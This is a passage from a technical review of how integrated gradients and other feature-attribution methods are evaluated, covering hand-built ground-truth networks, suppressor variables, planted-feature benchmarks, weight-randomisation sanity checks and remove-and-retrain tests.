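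The product readout gives a clearer comparison, and IG did best overall. The plain gradient fell to chance level because the output had saturated. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in 99.8% of about 99,000 molecules that contained a motif. Shapley value sampling did so in 86%, but the researchers tested it on at most 100 molecules per motif because it is slow. Its results improved when it used more samples. In molecules without the motif, IG never gave any atom a score that stood out from the rest.

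Integrated gradients made errors mainly on a few motifs. It ranked the atoms imperfectly in 173 of 1,137 molecules (15%) for one motif, in 2 of 31 for another, and in 39 of 7,660 for a third. The networks were built by hand to follow a known rule, so a learned shortcut cannot explain the errors.

### Credit from half-present features

A function with two features shows how IG can credit something irrelevant:

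f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1))

If real inputs are always fully on (1) or fully off (0), as an atom is either present or absent, the output is 1 when x₁ is on and 0 when x₁ is off. Switching x₂ therefore never changes the output for any real input.

With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), both features equal α along IG's path, and the expression inside the function is 3α − 1. The output stays at 0 until α = 1/3, rises to 1 at α = 2/3, and then stays there. During the rise, which lasts for a third of the path, the slope is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so IG gives x₁ a score of 2/3 and x₂ a score of 1/3.

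IG gives x₂ a third of the credit because the path passes through half-on inputs, where x₂ affects the output. At x₁ = 1/2, switching x₂ on raises the output from 0 to 1. The scores satisfy completeness, and they do not break the rule that unused features score zero, since the function depends on x₂ at inputs that never occur. The Shapley rule, which uses only on and off values here, gives the scores (1, 0). So does a path that moves one feature at a time, whichever feature moves first.

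WOMBAT's scoring would count IG's answer as perfect, because x₁ still outranks x₂. The 15% error rate therefore covers only cases in which an irrelevant atom scored at least as high as a relevant one. Such a case arises if f is multiplied by min(1, 3x₃), where x₃ is a third feature, so that the output for real inputs is 1 only when x₁ and x₃ are both on. Along the path, the new factor reaches 1 at α = 1/3, and x₃ has no effect after that. Until that point f is 0, so x₃ gets no credit. The scores for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which places the irrelevant x₂ above the essential x₃.

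Matuszek and colleagues traced a similar process through one of their networks. The motif with the 15% error rate includes a nitrogen atom with two identical two-carbon chains. That nitrogen can have three carbon neighbours or, if it is positively charged, four. The network handles these cases with separate units, one of which responds only when the nitrogen has at least four carbon neighbours. In a real molecule with four, each carbon sends this unit a message of 1, and the unit computes ReLU(4 − 3) = 1. Along its path, IG scales the sender, receiver and bond by α, so each message is α³ and the unit computes ReLU(4α³ − 3).

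This is zero until α reaches about 0.91. After that, a small increase in any of the four carbons, even one outside the motif, increases the unit's activation, and later layers carry the effect to the output. In the molecule examined, the gradient for the outside carbon spiked near α = 0.98, and that carbon received more credit than two atoms in the motif. The network classifies this molecule correctly with or without the outside carbon, but the output can drop to 0 if that carbon is only partly present while everything else is fully present.

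The errors for the motif with 31 molecules had a similar cause. In one, a ring carbon outranked a nitrogen that belonged to the motif. Varying that carbon from absent to present never changed the output when the rest of the molecule was intact. The carbon had an effect only when the rest of the molecule was slightly below full strength.

### A network designed to defeat IG

The researchers then altered a network to make this happen much more often. They chose a motif in which a carbon has one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen, and a bond to one other atom. The original network detects this motif in a single layer, and IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules tested.

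The altered network has six layers. The first marks suitable carbons and oxygens and gives every atom that has a neighbour a "bonded" signal. The next four layers pass the carbon and oxygen marks along only if a neighbouring atom has the "bonded" signal. The last layer checks for a double bond between a marked carbon and a marked oxygen. In a real molecule, every atom with a neighbour has the "bonded" signal, so the condition always holds and the four middle layers change nothing.

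On the path used by integrated gradients (IG), all the atoms are only partly present, and the strength of each mark depends on the atoms around it. Those surrounding atoms therefore have nonzero gradients, and IG gives credit to parts of the molecule irrelevant to the rule. It ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules. The mean AUROC was still 0.97, so the motif usually remained near the top, but a reader could not tell from the scores exactly where it ended.

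The two networks make identical predictions on real molecules but compute different functions when atoms are partly present, so implementation invariance does not require their scores to match. In the earlier example with x₂ = x₁, the models agreed everywhere on IG's path and differed only beside it. Here the path itself leaves the set of possible inputs, so the scores can differ without anyone adding steep slopes in unused directions.

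### What counts as using an atom

A high IG score for the outside carbon in the nitrogen example would mislead a chemist who asks which atoms led the network to detect the motif, because the network would reach the same answer without that carbon. One could still argue that IG describes these networks correctly, since the carbon does affect the computation by determining which of two units responds. But IG also uses the network's behaviour on inputs containing fractions of an atom, which cannot affect any real prediction because no molecule contains them. This problem is less severe for photographs, where an input at half brightness is at least a possible picture.

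The comparison with other methods also depends on how the researchers built the networks. PGExplainer scores a bond using the final features of the two atoms it joins, and in these networks most atoms' final features are all zero. This helps to explain PGExplainer's poor results, which may be a poor guide to how it performs on trained networks.

Matuszek and colleagues also built a network from a more conventional type of layer to detect molecules that contain both a bonded fluorine and a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. IG did not rank the atoms perfectly in any of 9,999 molecules, and its mean AUROC was 0.708. IG gives oxygen no credit because the network represents it by a row of zeros, which is also the baseline. It also gives none to the atom next to the fluorine, which matters only because the fluorine needs a neighbour to receive its message. These omissions, more than the half-present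 atoms, explain why the result looks worse than the 15% error rate. No other method did well either. The best result was three perfect rankings for the plain gradient, which the researchers consider accidental.

Matuszek and colleagues stress that WOMBAT shows a failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. They also advise against using it to rank methods. The 15% depends on their decision to count three and four carbon neighbours with separate units, and a trained network might solve that problem differently. They hypothesize that the effect could be stronger in networks that let more irrelevant atoms contribute to each message. A method that fails on a network with a known rule could fail on others too, and with a trained network the user would have no known rule to check the results against.

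### An earlier network that counts colours

Zhang and colleagues built an image network that exposes a different weakness in integrated gradients. The network counts the pixels of each colour to identify which of several colours covers the most. Every image has coloured patches on a very dark grey background. Every pixel in the patches is relevant, because adding or removing one changes a count.

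The researchers used a score that combines how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels with how much of the relevant area it covers, and set the pass mark at 0.5. IG failed with a black baseline and passed with the exact background colour as the baseline, although the two colours differ by only 20 on a scale of 0 to 255.

IG's success with the exact background as the baseline is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. Pixels that match the baseline always score zero, so no credit can fall outside the patches, whatever the network does. IG's failure with a black baseline is more informative, because users of real photographs cannot look up the true baseline.

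### Features planted in the training data

Other researchers had tried to get ground truth without setting weights by hand. They planted a feature in the data that reveals the answer, trained a network, and checked whether attributions pointed to that feature. This tests normally trained networks, but the researcher has to infer what the network learned. Zhang and colleagues showed that this inference can be wrong by training a network on images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data while ignoring the objects in the centre. An attribution that gave those objects no credit would have been correct, but it would have failed a test based on the planted features.

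*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which the network has to identify. The other, the null block, contains the same pattern of lines whatever the digit is. The trained networks were 99.99% accurate, and erasing the null block left almost every prediction unchanged.

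The main experiments in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* used plain gradients, which highlighted the null block as well as the digit. An appendix reports the same result for IG. When Shah and colleagues trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, both methods highlighted only the digit. The researchers concluded that the scores for one image also mark places where the digit appears in other images, and called this "feature leakage".

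"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" also proves that leakage must occur for plain gradients in a simplified version of BlockMNIST, for one type of network. The proof does not extend to IG, because if the simplified data contain no noise, every position without a signal is zero, and IG with a baseline of zeros gives those positions no credit. The null block in BlockMNIST itself isn't blank, so IG can give it credit.

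Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, later measured the leakage with IG. The overall size of the scores in the null block, which would ideally be zero, was 3.66 for a normally trained network and 2.31 after a strong form of adversarial training. Their own training method reduced it to 2.26, but accuracy fell from 99.1% to 93.1%. This measure depends on the scale of the network's outputs, so part of a reduction could come from smaller scores everywhere.

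Unlike Shah and colleagues, Yang and colleagues trust these IG scores and conclude that the network relies on the null block. The erasure test seems to count against this conclusion, but the network's output can change without changing the predicted label. The planted data can't settle whether the network uses the null block, because they establish only that the block is useless for the task. Even that is harder to establish than it looks, as the example of age and blood pressure showed.

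Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made it much more certain that a network relied on the planted feature. They took photographs of two similar bird species, reassigned the labels at random, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred border, to every image with one of the two labels. A network that does well on new images must use the artefact, because nothing else predicts the label. It may also use the artefact's absence, so the researchers counted credit anywhere the artefact could have appeared, even in images without it.

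Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested five attribution methods on the 70% that reached an accuracy above 95%. The most successful method was GradientSHAP, which the SHAP software's documentation identifies as expected gradients, the extension of IG that averages over baselines from the data. On average, it placed 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image, which is better than scores spread at random but still leaves almost a third of the credit elsewhere. Its success also varied with the type of artefact. Zhou and colleagues did not test IG with a single baseline, so the result applies to a closely related method.

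The missing 31% may not be an error, because the network may also respond to the birds, for instance if it has memorised some of the training photographs. High accuracy proves that a network uses the artefact, but not that it ignores everything else. Zhou and colleagues argue that the effect of other features must be small in a network that is over 95% accurate. That is reasonable for the final label, but a feature can shift the output without changing the label. A researcher who sets the weights by hand can check directly whether it does.

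## Tests on data where a useful feature is unrelated to the answer

An attribution can correctly identify the features a model uses and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world, because a good model may use a feature that is unrelated to the answer. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. The model uses it to cancel noise in another feature, as with age and blood pressure in the earlier example.

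### A worked example

Suppose a model has to predict z from two measurements:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

Here d is noise unrelated to z. In the blood pressure example, x₁ is the reading, d is the normal level for the patient's age, and z is the excess that indicates disease. Alone, x₂ is useless for predicting z, and x₁ predicts it imprecisely because it also contains d. The best model is x₁ − x₂, which equals z exactly.

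For a linear model, the IG score of each feature is its weight times its change from the baseline. If z = 1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and a baseline of zero gives scores of 4 and −3. These add up to the output of 1, as completeness requires, but x₂ gets a large score even though it is unrelated to z.

The scores also change with the noise when the answer stays the same:

| z | d | Inputs (x₁, x₂) | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
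|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | (−2, −3) | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the last row, x₂ appears to be the only evidence for the prediction. If z is either 1 or −1 and d follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, x₂ gets the larger absolute score for about 43% of inputs.

A different baseline can remove the problem. For the input (4, 3), the baseline (3, 3) contains the same noise, and the scores become 1 and 0. But to choose this baseline, the user has to know already that x₂ measures only noise, which is what many users hope to learn from the scores.

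### The general result for linear models

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a more general version. The answer z is 1 or −1 and appears only in x₁, while both features contain noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. If the best classifier gives x₁ a weight of w, it gives x₂ a weight of −w·c·s₁/s₂. The IG scores are therefore

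IG₁ = w(x₁ − x₁′)

IG₂ = −w·c·(s₁/s₂)·(x₂ − x₂′)

The suppressor gets credit whenever the noise is correlated and x₂ differs from its baseline value.

The formula printed in the paper has half the difference of the squares, such as ½(x₁² − x₁′²), where the formulas above have x₁ − x₁′. The printed formula does not follow from the paper's own definition of IG, and it violates completeness. In the worked example, it would give scores of 8 and −4.5, which add up to 3.5, although the output rises by 1. The paper's conclusion about suppressors still holds after this correction, with one exception. Wilming and colleagues write that x₂ gets a non-zero score for any baseline other than the input itself, but its score is zero for every baseline that has the same value of x₂ as the input.

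They also warn that ranking features does not help, because a suppressor can have about twice the weight of the informative feature, as in their example with c = −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15. This problem is less serious for IG than for the plain gradient, because IG multiplies the weight by the feature's change from the baseline, and x₂ varies much less than x₁ in this example. With a baseline of zero, the typical size (root mean square) of the IG score is about 0.62 for x₁ and 0.35 for x₂, though the order can still reverse for a particular input.

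Wilming and colleagues show that, like IG, the plain gradient, LIME and the two main versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor. So does pixel flipping, a form of deletion test. A researcher who checked IG's scores with pixel flipping would find that removing x₂ makes the predictions worse, and might wrongly take this as proof that x₂ is related to z.

The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the worked example, the output is z and x₂ is d, so their covariance is zero.

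### Hidden shapes on noisy backgrounds

To test image networks, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in images of 64 × 64 pixels. They created four tasks, each with 40,000 images per type of background:

- In the linear task, the network has to tell a T near the top left from an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes and positions, but the shape scales the background instead of being added to it.
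- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.
- In the rigid task, a T or an L appears anywhere in the image, in any of four rotations.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes the noise similar in neighbouring pixels, so a network can use the pixels beside a shape to estimate and subtract the noise underneath it. Those neighbouring pixels are suppressors, and the benchmark counts only the pixels of the shapes as correct.

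The researchers applied 16 attribution methods, including IG with a baseline of zero, to three types of network that had reached at least 80% accuracy. They measured the share of the attribution that fell on correct pixels and how far the attribution would have to move across the image to match the correct map.

Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. Clark and colleagues plot IG's scores but don't state an average, and they say the methods performed fairly similarly within most tasks. No method was best overall. On the rigid and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that ignores the network.

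Suppressors may not explain the whole drop, because the researchers set the strength of the shapes separately for each background. In the multiplicative task, the strength was 0.64 with independent noise and 0.04 with smoothed noise. Only the XOR task used the same strength for both. There is still good evidence that the networks exploited the smoothed noise. In the linear task, a linear model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter.

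The edge detector's success is also partly due to the benchmark, where shapes with clear edges stand out against a smooth background. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) tuned the settings of IG and the other methods, then reran the linear, XOR and rigid tasks with independent and smoothed noise. They also tested brain scans with artificial lesions, where edge detectors lost their advantage.

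They also proposed PatternLocal, a remedy that extends Pattern to non-linear models. It approximates the model near the input with a linear one, then measures how each feature varies with that approximation's output in nearby training examples. PatternLocal did much better than the other attribution methods on the XOR and rigid tasks, but on the rigid task with smoothed noise it was no better than the edge detectors. It needs representative training data near each input, and it assumes that images line up with one another, which is often true of medical scans but isn't true of ordinary photographs.

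A small example from the same paper has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the answer is the sign of s₁ × s₂. A model can compute this product as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Gjølbye and colleagues show that the plain gradient, LIME and KernelSHAP all assign importance to x₃, which is only noise. IG also does this. With a baseline of zero, the gradient grows in proportion to the distance along the path, so each IG score is half the product of the feature's value and its gradient at the input. If s₁ = 1, s₂ = −1 and d = 3, the inputs are 4, −4 and 3, and the scores are −2, −2 and 3, so the noise feature gets the score with the largest magnitude.

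### Watermarks on cats and dogs

If attributions show what a network has learned, they should differ between a network trained on an informative watermark and one trained on a meaningless watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the first version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks. The AUROC of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when they were tested on the second, which shows that they relied on the watermark.

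The researchers then calculated the ratio of the average size of the scores in the watermark's area to the average over the whole image. This ratio was typically about two when the test image contained the watermark, regardless of how the network had been trained, and about one when it didn't. For IG, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 64% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained 2%.

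They repeated the experiment with an inverted colour encoding, in which darker pixels have higher values. The networks were about as accurate as before, but for those trained on the first two versions, adding the watermark now reduced IG's relative score for that area. This would be expected with the usual baseline of zero, because inversion moves the bright watermark's values closer to zero.

Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect conspicuous features of the test image and depend little on the model. The inversion result is good evidence that IG's scores depend on how colours are encoded. The 2% figure is harder to interpret because the measure ignores the sign of the scores. A network that treats the watermark as evidence for a dog and one that subtracts it from the picture both use the watermark. Even so, someone looking for shortcuts would have seen much the same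 IG map whether or not the network had learned one.

### Two forecasting models that agree on all realistic data

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) tests attributions on models that forecast the next value of a series from an earlier value x₁ and a later value x₂. In the table, β, γ and δ are fixed non-zero numbers. Models A and C receive data in which x₂ is exactly δx₁, so their forecasts are identical, as with the deliberately altered models described earlier. In Model B's data, x₂ is δx₁ plus random noise. The table shows the average size of the score each method gives x₁.

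| Model | Formula | IG | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP | FIT | Dynamask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | βx₂ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | βx₂ + γx₁ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| C | βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

IG credits x₁ in model C but not in model A, although the two models cannot be told apart on any realistic series. The figures follow from the general rule for linear models. With a baseline of zero, the score of x₁ is γx₁ in model B and −γδx₁ in model C. If γ and δ are both 0.5 and x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, the average absolute value of x₁ is about 0.8, so the average absolute score is 0.40 in model B and 0.20 in model C.

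The 0.20 counts as an error under the paper's two requirements. Models that agree on all realistic data must get the same scores, and a feature must get zero if it adds no information about the output once the other features are known.

The second requirement is too strong here. Because x₂ is always δx₁, knowing x₁ also determines x₂, so x₂ should get zero too, leaving nothing to explain the forecast. Model A could also be written as βδx₁, which gives the same forecasts without using x₂. The first requirement therefore implies that models A and C should get the same scores, but we cannot establish from the data that the correct score for x₁ is zero.

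FIT and Dynamask, two methods designed for time series, avoid IG's error by replacing features with more realistic values. But FIT also gives x₁ a score of zero in model B, which does use x₁ directly, and Dynamask barely detects it.

### True to the model or true to the data

For the formulas βx₂ and βδx₁, no method that divides up the whole output can be true to both the model and the data. Each formula uses only one feature, so a method that is true to the model must give all the credit to x₂ in the first and to x₁ in the second. But a method that is true to the data must give both formulas the same scores, because their outputs are equal whenever x₂ = δx₁.

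Haufe and colleagues propose that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it has a statistical association with the answer, because most uses of attributions rely on this being true. Doctors rely on it when they check whether a diagnosis rests on sensible features, as do scientists when they search for the genes behind a disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give the example of a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model corrects for sex, but a clinician who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that it affects the risk of disease.

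Haufe and colleagues blame the way researchers develop these methods: they usually start with an algorithm and then look for uses, so nobody has stated what a correct score would be. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know and turn it into a formal problem before they design a method, then analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers. This would produce several kinds of explanation. A developer who wants to delete unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses, whereas a doctor worried about misleading correlations needs to know how those features relate to the disease.

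If scores should describe the model, then the score for x₂ is right, because the output does depend on x₂, and the reader's inference about z is wrong. Chen and colleagues prefer this view for most applications, since the aim is usually to explain the model. Their example is a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. One version of SHAP breaks the correlations between features, and for a linear model it scores each feature by multiplying its weight by its value minus its average. IG gives the same scores if the baseline is the average borrower.

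Chen and colleagues reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were ranked by these scores than by a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features. The test favours these scores because, in a linear model, each score exactly equals the change from resetting that feature. But it is the right test for an applicant who wants a different prediction from the bank's model.

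In their other example, the data matter more than the model. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, and trained a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The version of SHAP that follows correlations found more of the 40 genes, because it also credited genes the model had not picked. The researchers got part of this benefit without changing the attribution method, by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Scores that were true to that model also found more of the 40.

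Following the correlations requires an estimate of how the features vary together, and *ExplainerPFN* notes that such methods inherit any errors in that estimate. They also don't solve the suppressor problem. In the worked example, if z and d are normally distributed with variances of 1 and 9, this version of SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.7. It gives the suppressor, x₂, a score of 0.3 because knowing d helps to predict z once x₁ is known.

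Requiring a statistical association also causes a problem in the XOR task. Every pixel in the two shapes is as likely to be light as dark in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the answer. Taken literally, the rule of Haufe and colleagues would forbid credit for the shapes that determine the class. Clark and colleagues avoid this in XAI-TRIS by also accepting features that are linked to the answer "by construction". Accepting any feature that helps in combination with others would include suppressors as well. To distinguish suppressors from features like the XOR shapes, one must know how the data arose, which a scientist using a model to make discoveries may not know.

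The verdict on each result therefore depends on what the scores are for:

| Result | If scores should describe the model | If scores should describe the data |
|---|---|---|
| IG gives x₂ a score of −3 in the worked example | Correct. With x₁ fixed at 4, raising x₂ from 0 to 3 lowers the output by 3. | Wrong, because x₂ is unrelated to z. |
| Attributions fall on background pixels in XAI-TRIS | Undecided, because the benchmark does not establish which background pixels each network used. | Wrong, because those pixels are unrelated to the class. |
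| IG credits x₁ in model C but not in model A | Correct, because only model C's formula contains x₁. | Wrong, because the models agree on all realistic data. |

On either view, a non-zero IG score is not evidence that a feature is related to the answer, and it doesn't show that the output varies with that feature in practice. If a patient's normal level d rises, x₁ and x₂ rise together, and the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same. The output changes only if someone edits x₂ in the record and leaves x₁ alone.

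This matters when an auditor is checking for discrimination. Suppose d is the normal level of the disease marker for the patient's sex. The model subtracts d, so its output does not vary with sex, but IG gives x₂ a large score. If the auditor therefore has x₂ removed, the retrained model will have only x₁ = z + d as input, and its predictions will depend on sex.

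## Tests that randomise weights or remove features from trained classifiers

Clark and colleagues found that IG maps of cats and dogs looked much the same whatever the network had learned about the watermark. A more drastic experiment destroys everything a network has learned and checks whether the map changes. Tests of this kind use ordinary trained classifiers, for which nobody knows the right attribution in advance. Researchers therefore have to judge the maps by indirect signs of quality, and they have disputed most of the resulting conclusions about IG.

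### Scrambling the weights

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training. If an attribution map stays the same after random numbers replace the weights, the map cannot be describing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this argument into a test. (The input-shift test works the other way round, because there the network's behaviour stays fixed and the scores should too.)

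"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" computed a saliency map for a trained network, randomised the last layer, computed the map again, and continued in this way towards the first layer. This took 17 stages for the image network Inception v3. At each stage, the paper compared the new map with the original by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation and structural similarity. Rank correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Structural similarity compares the maps patch by patch.

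The plain gradient passed because its maps changed when layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. IG's result was mixed. In its map of a junco, a small bird, the bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high for absolute scores, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

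In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks to over 95% accuracy on them, which the networks could reach only by memorising the labels. Many attributions in the integrated gradients maps changed sign, but the handwritten digits were still clearly visible. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a genuine explanation.

Three pixels are enough to show how both results can hold at once. Suppose a linear model receives pixels of brightness 0, 0.1 and 1, and the baseline is black. Each IG score is then the brightness times the weight. Trained weights of 2, −1 and 1 give scores of 0, −0.1 and 1. Scrambled weights of −1, 2 and −2 give 0, 0.2 and −2. Ranked by size, the pixels come in the same order both times, with the brightest first. Ranked with their signs, the order reverses completely. The picture shows through because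 brightness is part of the formula, whatever the weights are. (The formula for IG on a linear model in the 2018 paper has a stray factor of 1/2, which would violate completeness, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

### The reply from IG's inventors

*A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) responded to an earlier workshop version of the test, which had used absolute values. It showed that the high correlation on handwritten digits came from how the researchers had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black, and with a black baseline they score zero under any network, so they count as agreement between the maps. If half the entries in two lists are shared zeros and the rest are unrelated positive numbers, the rank correlation is above 0.8. With 80% shared zeros, it is about 0.98.

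Sundararajan and Taly therefore left out the black pixels. The correlation between the trained and scrambled networks' absolute scores then dropped sharply once the output layer was random, and levelled off at about 0.4. When they multiplied the digits by pairs of random vectors, with no network involved, the same correlation was 0.42, so the remaining similarity was what the digit alone would produce. When they used signed scores, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

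The two sides hardly disagree about the numbers, since the later version of the test includes the signed results as well. IG's scores depend on the weights, but someone looking at a heat map of absolute scores mainly sees the photograph and can't tell a trained network from one with randomised weights. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also write that this test did not show attribution methods to be untrustworthy, but that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy.

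Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, isolated the effect of the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) by running IG with and without it. On an Inception network, the maps without the factor looked random from the third stage of scrambling, and their structural similarity to the original was little more than half that of ordinary IG maps. On BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive, both versions changed immediately. A word enters BERT as a long list of numbers, and its score is the sum of the scores for those numbers, so positive and negative scores can cancel, and there is no input image that could remain visible in the map. The apparent insensitivity is therefore mostly a problem with images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare maps with and without the factor, though the version without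 it does not satisfy completeness.

### What the randomisation test rewards

A method that ignored the network and drew new random scores every time would do extremely well on the weight-randomisation test. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) proved that, among pairs of maps that are not negatively related, unrelated maps have the lowest expected structural similarity. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps the plain gradient pass, so a method can rank higher on this test partly because its maps are noisy.

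The test also assumes that a scrambled network has nothing in common with the original, which is false until the scrambling reaches the lowest layer. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can, so a faithful method should give the grass a score of zero both before and after the upper layers are scrambled. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one unit's activation is ten times another's and their weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker unit contributes more only about 6% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map should not have changed much.

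Binder and colleagues had started from an occlusion test on three image networks, replacing the highest-scoring patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat IG and the plain gradient, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking in the randomisation test. Several of the researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test, but their mathematical objections don't depend on that connection. The occlusion result is harder to interpret, because guided backpropagation beat IG even though its maps hardly depend on the upper layers. A method can apparently do well at occlusion by marking whatever is conspicuous in the picture.

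Whether a method passes the weight-randomisation test also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its map for the trained network focused on the object that mattered. With a photograph of a single bird, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the bird, so the test can't distinguish them.

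Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the test but would use it only to check whether randomising the weights changes the scores at all. IG passes this check if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

### Removing features from the input

Removal tests leave the trained network unchanged. The researcher ranks the features by score, replaces the top 10%, 20% and so on with a neutral value, and records how far the output falls. A steeper fall is supposed to mean better scores. But a photograph with many patches greyed out is unlike anything in the training data, which is why IG's inventors distrusted such tests. On the networks that Zhang and colleagues built by hand, an insertion test could rank the attribution methods in an order almost unrelated to the correct one.

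Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural texts become for a language model when important words are masked or deleted. They counted a text as off-data if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of ordinary sentences from the same dataset. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, replacing important words with a "mask" marker put 93% to 99% of the texts off-data. Deleting the words put 20% to 81% off-data, depending on which attribution method had chosen them.

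For a version of Gemma-2b that they had fine-tuned to classify the texts, the share was below 3% with every kind of replacement. They conclude that fine-tuned models tolerate damaged text. Fine-tuning may instead have made the model's probabilities a worse guide to what ordinary text looks like. The measure relies on those probabilities, and the damaged sentences were no more natural than before.

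### Removing features and retraining

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new network on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels carried information, not that the test images were unlike the training images. In this test, IG and several other popular methods identified informative pixels no better than random scores did.

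Retraining creates a new difficulty because the scores were computed for the original network, not the retrained one. For the earlier model f(x) = x₁, with data in which x₂ always equals x₁, IG correctly gives x₂ a score of zero. If a researcher removes x₁ and retrains, the new model uses x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the test counts against IG even though its scores were correct.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that ROAR also mishandles the sign of the scores. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so pixels with large negative scores always remain. Suppose wheels appear equally often in photographs of cars and trucks, and the network counts them as evidence for a car. The wheels have positive scores in car pictures, where ROAR removes them, and negative scores in truck pictures, where they stay. Wheels did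 not distinguish cars from trucks in the original data, but after the removal they appear only in truck pictures, and the retrained network learns to identify trucks by them.

Cai and colleagues repeated ROAR on three sets of images, removing 90% of the pixels. They also tried the reverse, keeping the 10% with the highest scores and retraining on those. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy.

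| Data | Random 10% kept | IG's highest scores removed (lower is better) | IG's highest scores kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

Under ROAR, IG again looks worse than random on all three datasets. The pixels it ranked lowest were enough to identify 97% of the digits. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring pixels instead, IG beat random selection, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was 0.4 points, within the variation between runs.

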